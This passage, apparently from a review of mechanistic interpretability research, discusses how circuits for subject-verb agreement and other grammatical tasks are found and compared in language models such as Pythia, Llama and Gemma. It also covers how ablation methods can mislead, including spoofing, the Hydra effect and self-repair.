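A circuit found with one template might depend on features of that template. Yao and colleagues therefore tested it on other structures and on 80 sentence openings from Wikipedia, such as "The origins of Imagism", for which they wrote counterparts with the other form of the subject:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
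| Relative clause about the subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No intervening words | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked with 13 new subjects (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%). Almost all of the Wikipedia examples begin with "The" and the subject, as the original template does. The circuit does not depend on the subject being in that position, since sufficiency was 85% when the sentence began with a phrase like "At the office".

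The structure that the replacement activations came from also hardly mattered, unless it had no words between subject and verb. Activations from that structure gave a sufficiency of only 53–59% in the other structures. This fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 handles adjacent subjects and verbs differently.

The clearest failure occurred when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and after the swap the model still preferred the verb that matched the original subject. The intact model handled these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, so it must use other components for them. Yao and colleagues suspect that the eight neurons near the output work only when the preceding word is a noun.

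### What the small circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues present the circuit as the main route for grammatical number in Pythia-1b, but not the complete mechanism. L15 H2 remains a weaker second route, and L13 H7 also takes some of the number information from the preposition, where other neurons process it.

The circuit begins at layer 1 because ablating the MLP in layer 0 does too much damage. Replacing that MLP's activations at the subject with their average made the model much worse at predicting the verb, whereas the same ablation in layer 5 had almost no effect. Yao and colleagues think that layer 0 may construct the information about whether the noun is singular or plural, which the circuit then amplifies and carries.

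The circuit also does not explain how the model identifies the subject. In "The guard near the doctors", L13 H7 has to take its information from "guard" rather than "doctors", which is the part of the task that requires syntax. The experimenters chose the subject's position themselves when they intervened on the ten plural detectors. Relevance patching could not have found neurons that direct the head's attention, because it treats attention weights as constants. The boundary detectors that Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M may be part of the answer.

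### Different seeds, different locations

Comparing the ten Pythia-410M models can show whether the same parts of the model handle agreement each time training is repeated. Nine of them come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which retrained small Pythia models on the same text with different random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting weights and how the text is ordered and grouped during training.

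| Seed | Neurons needed, step 2,000 | Step 50,000 | Step 143,000 | Leading head, step 2,000 | Leading head, step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 14 | 12 | L22 H11 | L22 H11 |
| 1 | 462 | 12 | 6 | L19 H15 | L19 H15 |
| 2 | 345 | 23 | 48 | L23 H10 | L21 H9 |
| 3 | 491 | 12 | 30 | L23 H11 | L23 H0 |
| 4 | 446 | 35 | 255 | L17 H8 | L22 H6 |
| 5 | 477 | 58 | 29 | L20 H15 | L20 H15 |
| 6 | 569 | 9 | 8 | L21 H6 | L22 H4 |
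| 7 | 473 | 16 | 14 | L17 H3 | L17 H3 |
| 8 | 467 | 15 | 14 | L22 H7 | L16 H13 |
| 9 | 472 | 36 | 58 | L23 H1 | L16 H14 |

Every model needed far fewer neurons at step 50,000 than at step 2,000. The leading head changed in six of the ten models, and the top three heads changed in all ten. No two models ended with the same leading head. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, but the leading heads' layers also varied, from 16 to 23.

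Seeds 3 and 4 broke the pattern late in training. Van der Wal and colleagues had identified these two as outliers because their prediction error jumped during training and they ended with unusual benchmark scores. The number of neurons needed for agreement rose when the error jumped. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to make verbs agree, then relearned it with a large circuit, and training ended before that circuit could shrink. Seed 3 kept the ability, but its final set of 30 neurons included none of the 12 in its set at step 50,000. Seeds 2 and 9 also needed more neurons at the end than at step 50,000, but they kept nearly all of their earlier ones.

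Studies of simpler attention heads show similar variation. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token appear after about 1,000 training steps in Pythia models, but in places that vary with the random seed. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to be predicted. When several training runs started from the same partly trained network, the induction heads ended up in nearly the same places if that network already had them, but in different places in each run if it did not. Models fine-tuned from one network may therefore share head locations that separately trained models do not.

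An ablation therefore locates a skill only in a particular network at a particular point in its training. Ablating L15 H7 in Pythia-1b would greatly impair agreement at step 2,000 but have almost no effect at the end of training. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that researchers should not treat a circuit as definitive unless it appears consistently across random initialisations. Researchers can seldom check this for large models, and the largest PolyPythias have 410 million parameters. A component's role seems to generalise better than its location, since in both Pythia-1b and the Gemma models, a head in the second half of the network carries the subject's number to the verb.

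## Comparing circuits across linguistic and non-linguistic tasks

A circuit for subject-verb agreement could be part of a larger system that handles all of grammar, or each grammatical rule could have its own circuit. The model could also have no components specific to grammar, and use the same ones for reasoning and factual recall. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the circuits for several tasks in the same model.

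### Formal and functional competence

Most of these comparisons rely on a distinction from *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2023). Formal linguistic competence is the ability to get the form of language right, including word endings, syntax and the meanings of words. For example, it is needed to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of situations and people. "The capital of France is Rome" is formally correct, but its factual mistake is a functional error.

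The distinction between formal and functional tasks comes from neuroscience. Syntax and word meaning activate the same regions within the brain's language areas, and these areas do not respond to logic or social reasoning. If a model were organised the same way, its circuits for formal tasks would overlap heavily with each other and hardly at all with its circuits for functional tasks.

### Circuits for ten tasks

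Hanna and colleagues tested this prediction in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. They chose five formal and five functional tasks and made 500 pairs of inputs for each. The two inputs in a pair have the same length but different answers. The last column of the table gives the average size of the resulting circuits, as a share of all the connections in the model:

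| Task | Example and answer | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal** | | |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | 0.71% |
| Gendered pronouns | Maria said that → she | 0.40% |
| Negative polarity | The customer that the managers liked has → never (not "ever") | 2.24% |
| Word categories | Roses are a type of → flower | 4.75% |
| Invented plurals | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults | 2.08% |
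| **Functional** | | |
| Names | Naming the person who receives something from Alice, when the text mentions only Alice and Bob → Bob | 3.24% |
| Boxes | Naming the object in one box, after a list of what each box holds → apple | 4.54% |
| Colours | Naming the colour of one of three objects just described | 3.00% |
| Years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or later | 1.05% |
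| Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris | 0.99% |

They also reversed the last task, asking for the country of a given capital, which brought the number of circuits per model to 11.

These circuits consist of edges. An edge is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input, where the components are attention heads and whole MLPs. To find the important edges, Hanna and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, a method that the same three researchers had introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). For an edge from component u to component v, it computes

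estimated effect = (u's output on the partner input − u's output on the original) · (average gradient of the score with respect to v's input)

The dot means that the method multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store the output of every component.
2. Compute the gradient at five points between the two inputs and average the results.
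3. Estimate the effect of every edge and rank the edges by the size of the effect, regardless of whether they help or hinder the task.
4. Keep the top n edges, and on every other edge replace the signal with its value on the partner input.
5. Find the smallest n for which the circuit's faithfulness reaches 85%.

Plain edge attribution patching uses the gradient at a single point. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* compared different numbers of points on three tasks. The circuit for the task about years was unfaithful with two points, but faithfulness was high on every task with three, and adding more points changed it little. Using five points therefore leaves a margin for error.

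### Three measures of similarity

Two of the measures that Hanna and colleagues used count shared edges. For circuits A and B,

intersection over union = edges in both ÷ edges in at least one

B's recall of A = edges in both ÷ edges in A

Intersection over union can mislead when circuits differ in size. For example, if circuit A has 100 edges and circuit B has those same edges plus 300 others, the score is only 100/400, or 0.25, although B contains all of A. Recall, the fraction of one circuit's edges that also appear in the other, is 1 for A's edges in B and 0.25 for B's edges in A.

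The real circuits differ even more in size. The circuits for gendered pronouns and word categories average 0.40% and 4.75%, so their score could not exceed about 0.08 even if one contained the other. The same calculation for every pair gives a median ceiling of about 0.33 for two formal tasks and 0.46 for a formal and a functional task. Size differences therefore limit scores between formal tasks more than scores between formal and functional tasks.

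The third measure, cross-task faithfulness, tests whether one task's circuit can perform another task. The experimenter runs the model on sentences from task A, keeps the edges in task B's circuit intact, and gives every other edge its value from A's partner sentences. The formula is the same as for ordinary faithfulness, so a score of 1 means B's circuit matches the full model on task A.

### Little overlap, even within grammar

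The median intersection over union between two tasks' circuits was 0.15 when both tasks were formal, 0.11 when both were functional, and 0.11 when one was formal and the other functional. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the models have no unified formal network like the one in the brain, because formal circuits overlap little more with each other than with functional ones.

However, a score of 0.15 indicates a modest degree of similarity, judging by the scores of other comparisons. Artificial circuits with randomly assigned edge strengths mostly scored below 0.02 against the real ones. The circuits for naming a country's capital and a capital's country scored only 0.43, although the tasks are nearly the same. Three versions of the task about years, phrased in terms of wars, prices or number sequences, scored between 0.25 and 0.31 in Llama.

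When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by their patterns of overlap, the groups mixed linguistic and non-linguistic tasks. Agreement, negative polarity and plurals of invented words formed a cluster, and the task about years joined it next. Word categories joined the tasks about names, boxes and colours. Some researchers would count knowing that a rose is a flower as knowledge of the world, which could explain where word categories were grouped but not why the task about years joined the linguistic cluster.

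Formal and functional circuits may overlap because the functional tasks are also written in English, so their circuits might contain the formal ones. The recall results did not support this, since large circuits covered much of the small ones whether they came from formal or functional tasks. Hanna and colleagues also rewrote the functional tasks without sentences, for example as "1842 < 18", and found new circuits for them in Llama. These circuits' overlap with the formal ones remained low but above zero.

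Every MLP appeared in every circuit, and 69% of the edges common to all tasks ran from one MLP to another. These edges spanned the whole depth of the model, so they are not confined to an early stage that recognises words. Excluding them at least halved the size of the circuits but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. An MLP has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can share a connection between MLPs and still use different neurons.

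### Testing one task's circuit on another task

Cross-task faithfulness separated formal from functional tasks more clearly. Its median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was stronger when they built circuits from whole components or from single coordinates of the components' outputs, but these circuits were much larger, often including a quarter or more of the model.

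The two measures disagree because counting treats all edges as equal. Suppose two circuits of 100 edges share only 10. Their intersection over union is 10 ÷ 190, or about 0.05. But if those 10 edges carry most of the relevant information, each circuit may perform the other's task well. In the task about years, for example, the circuits for the versions in words and in symbols overlapped very little, yet cross-task faithfulness indicated that they were highly similar. Conversely, two circuits that share 90 edges might fail at each other's tasks if one of the edges they don't share is the only route for a crucial piece of information.

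Hanna and colleagues argue that a good measure should capture whether two tasks use the same components to the same extent. Weighting each edge by its estimated effect would be unreliable because the estimates rank edges more accurately than they measure the size of each effect. Cross-task faithfulness avoids this problem because it measures performance directly, and edges with larger effects automatically count for more. Hanna and colleagues compare this measure to experiments in which people do two tasks at once, where interference suggests that the tasks draw on the same resources.

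This is a good argument for preferring cross-task faithfulness, but the measure has its own weaknesses. A circuit can score well on another task because it leaves out components that work against that task. Large circuits also tend to score higher. And 0.11 is low in absolute terms, since a typical formal circuit recovers about a ninth of the performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues therefore describe a loose collection of formal mechanisms that different tasks use in different combinations, rather than one system that every task needs.

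Some of the functional circuits may also be less reliable, because the models did not do well on every task. They were right only 55–79% of the time on the task about names, and OLMo scored 42% on the task about boxes.

### Neurons for language and neurons for reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a sharper separation in six larger models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They compared individual MLP neurons across 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they used gradients to estimate the effect of replacing each neuron's value with its value on a partner input, then kept the top 0.1% of neurons. On average, these sets overlapped by 12.9% for two tasks from the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks from different domains.

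Han and colleagues then ablated each task's neurons and tested the models on all the other tasks:

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is the double dissociation that most earlier lesion studies lacked. Models without the language neurons made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason, while models without the neurons for physical reasoning reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. Outlier units cannot easily explain the pattern, because removing a neuron that the whole network depends on would harm every domain. The main experiment could have exaggerated the selectivity because it used counterfactual ablation, which changes little in a task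 whose partner inputs do not differ in grammar. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, which do not have this limitation.

The results provide less evidence for a general grammar system. Of the eight language tasks, five test agreement and a sixth tests the plurals of invented words. The overlap among the language tasks may therefore come largely from neurons that handle agreement and number.

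GPT-2 could not do the reasoning tasks, and the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in it, which suggests that their separation in the larger models depends on being able to reason. But language still separated from the rest in GPT-2, so that division does not require the ability to reason and could partly reflect differences in the content or format of the tasks. However, Han and colleagues found that neuron overlap carries information beyond the similarity in meaning between prompts.

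### The same sum in digits and in words

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) controlled the format more tightly by varying the notation and the task separately. It used edge circuits in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar when the model had to calculate the answer. When it only had to convert the digits in the same expression into words, the circuit was quite different. Circuits therefore overlapped more between tasks with similar demands than between tasks with similar symbols.

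Circuits for arithmetic generally did poorly on agreement, pronouns and word categories, and circuits for those tasks generally did poorly on arithmetic. One exception was Llama's circuit for converting digits into words, which performed calculations reasonably well when it contained a fixed 2.5% of all edges. This kind of transfer was lower in tests on Qwen that used the smallest circuits to reach 85% faithfulness. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the fixed-size circuits included edges the conversion task did not need.

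The researchers also tested whether a model uses the same mechanism for nested structure in sentences and in arithmetic. One task was to identify the part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and the other was to identify the head word of the lowest constituent in a sentence such as "many students study". The circuit found for each task could not perform the other.

This is weak evidence against a shared parser. The sentence task uses a question phrased in linguistic terminology, and a model can use grammar without being able to answer it. The circuit for finding the first step of a sum also transferred imperfectly to calculating the result. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the models may solve arithmetic without parsing it step by step. If so, the arithmetic task would not have isolated a parser to compare.

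### A shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies

The comparisons so far included only a few grammatical rules, most of them about agreement. Other researchers have asked whether different constructions that follow the same principle share a mechanism. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "liked" has no object after it because "who", earlier in the sentence, fills that role. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty position the gap. "The man knows that the teacher liked her" has no filler, so the object has to follow the verb. Many constructions contain a dependency between a filler and a gap, including questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked".

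Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven of these constructions in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction a, of length 1, in the residual stream. If b is the activation on a sentence without a filler and s is the activation on its partner with one, the method replaces b with

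b + (s · a − b · a)a

This changes b only along the direction a, making it match s in that direction. Training adjusts a until the swap makes the model predict what should follow the partner sentence, such as a full stop right after "liked". The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the swap changes the odds. If "him" was four times as probable as the full stop before the swap and half as probable afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of eight, and the score is about 2.1.

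Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on six constructions and tested them on the seventh. In one-clause sentences, these directions had significantly larger effects on the new construction than on two controls, subject-verb agreement and the choice of what follows a transitive or intransitive verb. But transfer was weaker when the filler changed from a person to a thing, even within one construction, and a direction trained on one-clause sentences worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences. Frequent constructions tended to transfer to rarer ones, which suggests that the models use mechanisms learned from common sentences to handle uncommon ones.

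The experiment could not show which components were responsible, because the residual stream contains the sum of their outputs. Two constructions could use different heads that write similar information. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, therefore swapped the activations of individual heads and MLPs. In Pythia-1b, heads L7 H5, L7 H6 and L9 H2 had large effects across the filler-gap constructions. They carry information about the filler to the verb, where later MLPs use it to predict the next word. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences from a corpus. The 1B and 12B Gemma 3 models also had a shared mechanism.

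Kumon and Yanaka also repeated the search for a learned direction. The direction no longer worked well on sentences with new words and a new template, so it had apparently adapted to its training sentences. Swapping whole activations, which involves no training, gave consistent results on both sets of sentences. The finding that the constructions share a mechanism is therefore still supported. The strength of transfer between particular constructions is less certain, because Boguraev and colleagues measured it with learned directions.

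### No shared mechanism for negative polarity items

Negative polarity items are words like "ever" and "any" that need a suitable context. "No student has ever complained" is grammatical, but "The student has ever complained" is not. Besides negation, these contexts include questions ("Has the student ever complained?"), "if" clauses, phrases with "only", and superlatives ("the fastest runner I have ever seen"). Linguists have tried to find one property that all these contexts share, and a model might use such a property.

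Kumon and Yanaka tested eight of these contexts in the same way and found no shared mechanism. After "no", the information reached the final position in earlier layers than in other contexts. The most important attention and MLP layers were different in sentences with "if" and with superlatives. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the model has to combine syntax with the meaning of the licensing word, and that this meaning varies.

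The choice of sentences may have increased the contrast between the two phenomena. In five of the seven filler-gap examples, the filler is "who", and all seven follow one template. The contexts for negative polarity items share no such word and vary more in structure. But similar wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the filler-gap pattern also appeared where the filler was a phrase like "the man".

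The three filler-gap heads also affect other constructions. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the heads' activations by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP rose for most filler-gap sets that had room to improve. It also rose for negative polarity items, pronoun binding and quantifiers, and for agreement when a distracting phrase or clause came before the verb. The heads may therefore connect distant words in general.

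Kumon and Yanaka studied the same model in which Yao and colleagues had traced agreement mainly to L13 H7, so the two phenomena have different leading heads. The three earlier heads might help L13 H7 find the right noun, a step the agreement circuit does not explain, but neither study tested this.

### Do the findings conflict?

The studies seem to disagree about how much grammatical tasks share, but they compared different components in different ways:

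| Study | Components | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLPs | Formal and functional tasks | Overlap of 0.15 within grammar, 0.11 across the divide |
| Han and colleagues | Neurons inside MLPs | Four domains | Overlap of 12.9% within domains, 3.0% across |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Coordinates of the residual stream | 67 grammatical phenomena | Types of agreement share 15–23% of units |
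| Kumon and Yanaka | Heads and MLPs | Constructions within two phenomena | Shared heads for filler-gap dependencies only |

The papers disagree partly because they describe similar numbers differently. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected equally large sets of units and reported the share s that two sets have in common. Two sets of 100 units that share 20 have a union of 180, so their intersection over union is 20/180, and the general formula is s ÷ (2 − s). The 15–23% overlap they reported is therefore an intersection over union of 0.08–0.13, which is below the 0.15 that Hanna and colleagues found among formal tasks and described as little overlap.

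The two papers judged overlap by different standards. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement with other grammatical phenomena, where the scores were only 0.03–0.04, while Hanna and colleagues looked for something like the brain's undifferentiated language network. Absolute scores also depend on the kind and number of components in each set, so only differences within a study are informative. In all three overlap studies, related tasks overlapped more than unrelated ones, though only slightly more in Hanna and colleagues' edge circuits.

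The shared filler-gap heads are also compatible with Kryvosheieva and colleagues' conclusion that models have no general-purpose syntax units. They looked for units that respond to an error by the end of a sentence, whereas Kumon and Yanaka looked for heads that carry information needed to predict the next word. A head can carry such information for many constructions without responding to errors, and it writes to many coordinates of the residual stream rather than to one unit.

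Findings on negative polarity items conflict more seriously. Fekete and Bjerva's removal experiments suggested that BLiMP's sets on these items share heads in BERT, but Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism in Pythia-1b. Either the difference in model design or Fekete and Bjerva's use of trained add-on modules with BERT could explain the disagreement. Hanna and colleagues' results don't settle the question, because all their examples used the same kind of context, with and without a negative word. A direct test would apply both methods to the same sentences in one model, then ablate the heads that matter most after "no" and check whether "ever" still depends on the context in questions and conditionals.

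## When removal gives the wrong answer

Ablation can make an unimportant component look important if the replacement value itself disrupts the network, and it can miss an important component if others compensate for its loss. Researchers have studied both errors by testing ablation itself, though mostly on tasks other than grammar.

### Damage from the replacement value

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm from ablation. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, while spoofing gives those layers false information. Only the harm from deletion reflects what the ablated component contributed. Spoofing can occur when an experimenter overwrites the output of a head that carries the subject's number. If the new value comes from a sentence with a plural subject, the model may treat a singular subject as plural. If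 the new value conflicts with the output of other heads, later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, and their output may become erratic.

Any replacement value that does not depend on the current sentence deletes everything the component carried about that sentence. If two such values do different amounts of damage, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore use the value that does the least damage. Their method, optimal ablation, sets the component to the constant

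a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the predictions of the ablated and intact models

The constant a* is the fixed replacement for a component that does the least damage on average. Gradient descent finds it by starting from the component's mean and leaving the model's weights unchanged. No replacement that ignores the current sentence can do less damage on average. This includes a randomly drawn replacement, because its expected damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than a*.

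Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using the task of naming the person who receives something. They included resample ablation, which takes the value from a randomly chosen other input. The middle column of the table shows the damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from each method, for the median component:

| Replacement value | Damage from optimal ablation, as a share | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
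|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing thus caused about 89% of the damage from zero ablation and 67% of the damage from mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation, so it doesn't just exaggerate every effect by the same factor. Counterfactual ablation came closest to the optimal constant but still did slightly more damage, even though it deletes less information because the contrasting input shares most of its words with the original.

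The replacement value also affects circuit evaluations, in which the experimenter ablates most of the network at once. Researchers had built a circuit for the naming task by hand after studying how GPT-2 Small performs it. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, a search found smaller circuits whose predictions were 84–85% closer to the full model's than the hand-built circuit's were. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was 29% closer. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was.

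Optimal ablation can also mislead, because it fits its constants to the test sentences. If every test sentence had a plural subject, the best constant for a head that carries the subject's number would be its value for plurals, and the head would seem unnecessary. Mean ablation has the same problem, and a balanced set of singular and plural subjects avoids it. When an experimenter ablates everything outside a circuit, the fitted constants also add many trained parameters to the model, which could improve the circuit's score.

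The choice of replacement value also matters in tests of grammar. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' BLiMP tests, setting random units to an average value did over three times as much damage as setting them to zero.

One safeguard is to include sentences that the ablation should not affect. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes such a test, covering 13 phenomena, for features that may detect grammatical errors. If the features do detect errors, ablating them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable than ablating random features does, and should barely change the probability of grammatical sentences. An ablation that damages the model generally would usually fail this test, because it would make grammatical sentences less probable too.

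### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite error in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond. The replacements came from the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts.

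For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers that depend on the missing output. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and remeasured the direct effects of all later layers. In their main example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the preferred token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

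In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered the score of the preferred token. Ablating an attention layer that promoted this token made them lower it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle of the network, where changes in the attention and MLP layers together restored about 70% of the lost score. The MLP layers' share of the compensation grew with depth, reaching almost all of it for ablations at layer 23 of 32.

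Earlier researchers had seen similar backup behaviour in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which favours networks that can work without them. But DeepMind had trained its model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would have an effect similar to dropout's.

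### How complete is self-repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1b, for example, they applied resample ablation to each head on a million tokens of the model's training text. They defined

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct effect

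If a head adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. When a head was removed, the rest of the network might compensate for very little of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

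One is simple arithmetic. Before the model converts the residual stream into token scores, it divides the stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to a new value S′ and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it,

change in score = (S ÷ S′ − 1) × original score + (S ÷ S′) × change in direct effect

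Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S ÷ S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the head's contribution seems to remain even though no other component has reacted. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

The strength of the rescaling depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, S fell in 90.66% of cases with resample ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score even where that head had been helping. Zero ablation can therefore hide a useful component as well as make a useless one look important.

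In the other mechanism, neurons partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, a single neuron often made up for 10% or more of one head's direct effect, but which neuron did so varied between prompts.

### Can researchers still find circuits?

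Rushing and Nanda argue that circuit discovery may still work despite self-repair because it only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they remain at the top of the ranking even if self-repair hides much of their effect. This argument depends on self-repair being incomplete, and Rushing and Nanda warn that it may be complete on narrow sets of inputs. That warning is relevant to grammar because most agreement circuits were found using a handful of sentence templates. Rushing and Nanda also warn that uneven repair could put borderline components on the wrong side of the cut-off.

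Backup components are harder to find than the components they replace. In the naming task, earlier researchers had identified three main heads and eight backups in GPT-2 Small. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests two ways to distinguish the backups from the other 133 heads. The first ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, and it places a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. The second ranks heads by how much that effect grows after the three main heads are removed, and it places the backup higher 94% of the time. Researchers who already know the main heads can therefore find the backups without testing every pair of heads.

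### Opposition that was there before the ablation

The term "self-repair" suggests that components respond to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components already oppose the signal in the intact model and that ablation only releases their opposition. A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to the signal. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps.

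They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set the activation of each core neuron to

activation = m + λ × (value on this statement − value on its partner) ÷ 2

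where m is the midpoint between the two values. They call λ the dose:

- **λ = 1** leaves the neuron at its normal value.
- **λ = 0** puts it at the midpoint, where it favours neither verdict.
- **λ = −1** gives it the value from the partner statement, as in the swap test for sufficiency.

At each dose, they measured the contribution E of later "directions", meaning single neurons or fixed patterns in the output of a head or MLP. E is the amount by which the preference for the right verdict falls when the direction takes its value from the partner statement. A negative E means the direction works against the right verdict. The proposed law is

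E(λ) = own + γλ

A direction's contribution is a fixed amount, "own", plus the core's signal multiplied by a slope, γ. The fixed amount is what the direction contributes when the core is neutral. Directions with a negative slope are counterweights, which contribute less as the signal gets stronger, and those with a positive slope are relays, which pass the signal on.

An invented counterweight with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 contributes −1.0 in the intact model, 0.5 when the core is neutral and 2.0 when the core has its partner's value. Its response to the core follows the same rule in all three cases. An experimenter who compared only the first two numbers would see it switch from opposition to support, and might conclude that it had taken on a new role to repair the damage.

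Of the 81 directions tested, 68 followed the law, meaning their slopes differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for the whole network, because the researchers chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a direction's range, which is hard to reconcile with a backup that stays inactive until the signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well. The responses level off beyond −1, where the law no longer applies.

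The weights provide some evidence that does not depend on ablation. Directions whose input weights more closely matched the pattern the core writes tended to have steeper slopes (rank correlation 0.73), but the match did not predict whether a slope was positive or negative.

### Rereading earlier findings

On this account, a standard ablation applies a dose that the experimenter did not choose. A dose of 1 leaves a neuron at its own value, 0 moves it to the midpoint of the pair, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −3 on the true statement, well past the partner's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +3, which strengthens the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but the dose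 can be far from 0 for a pair on which the neuron's two values are nearly equal.

The account also means that a small drop in performance is not evidence that a head writes only a weak signal. If a head adds 1 to a score and the components that counteract it subtract 0.7 in response, ablation correctly measures the head's net effect in the intact model as 0.3, but the head's own contribution is 1.

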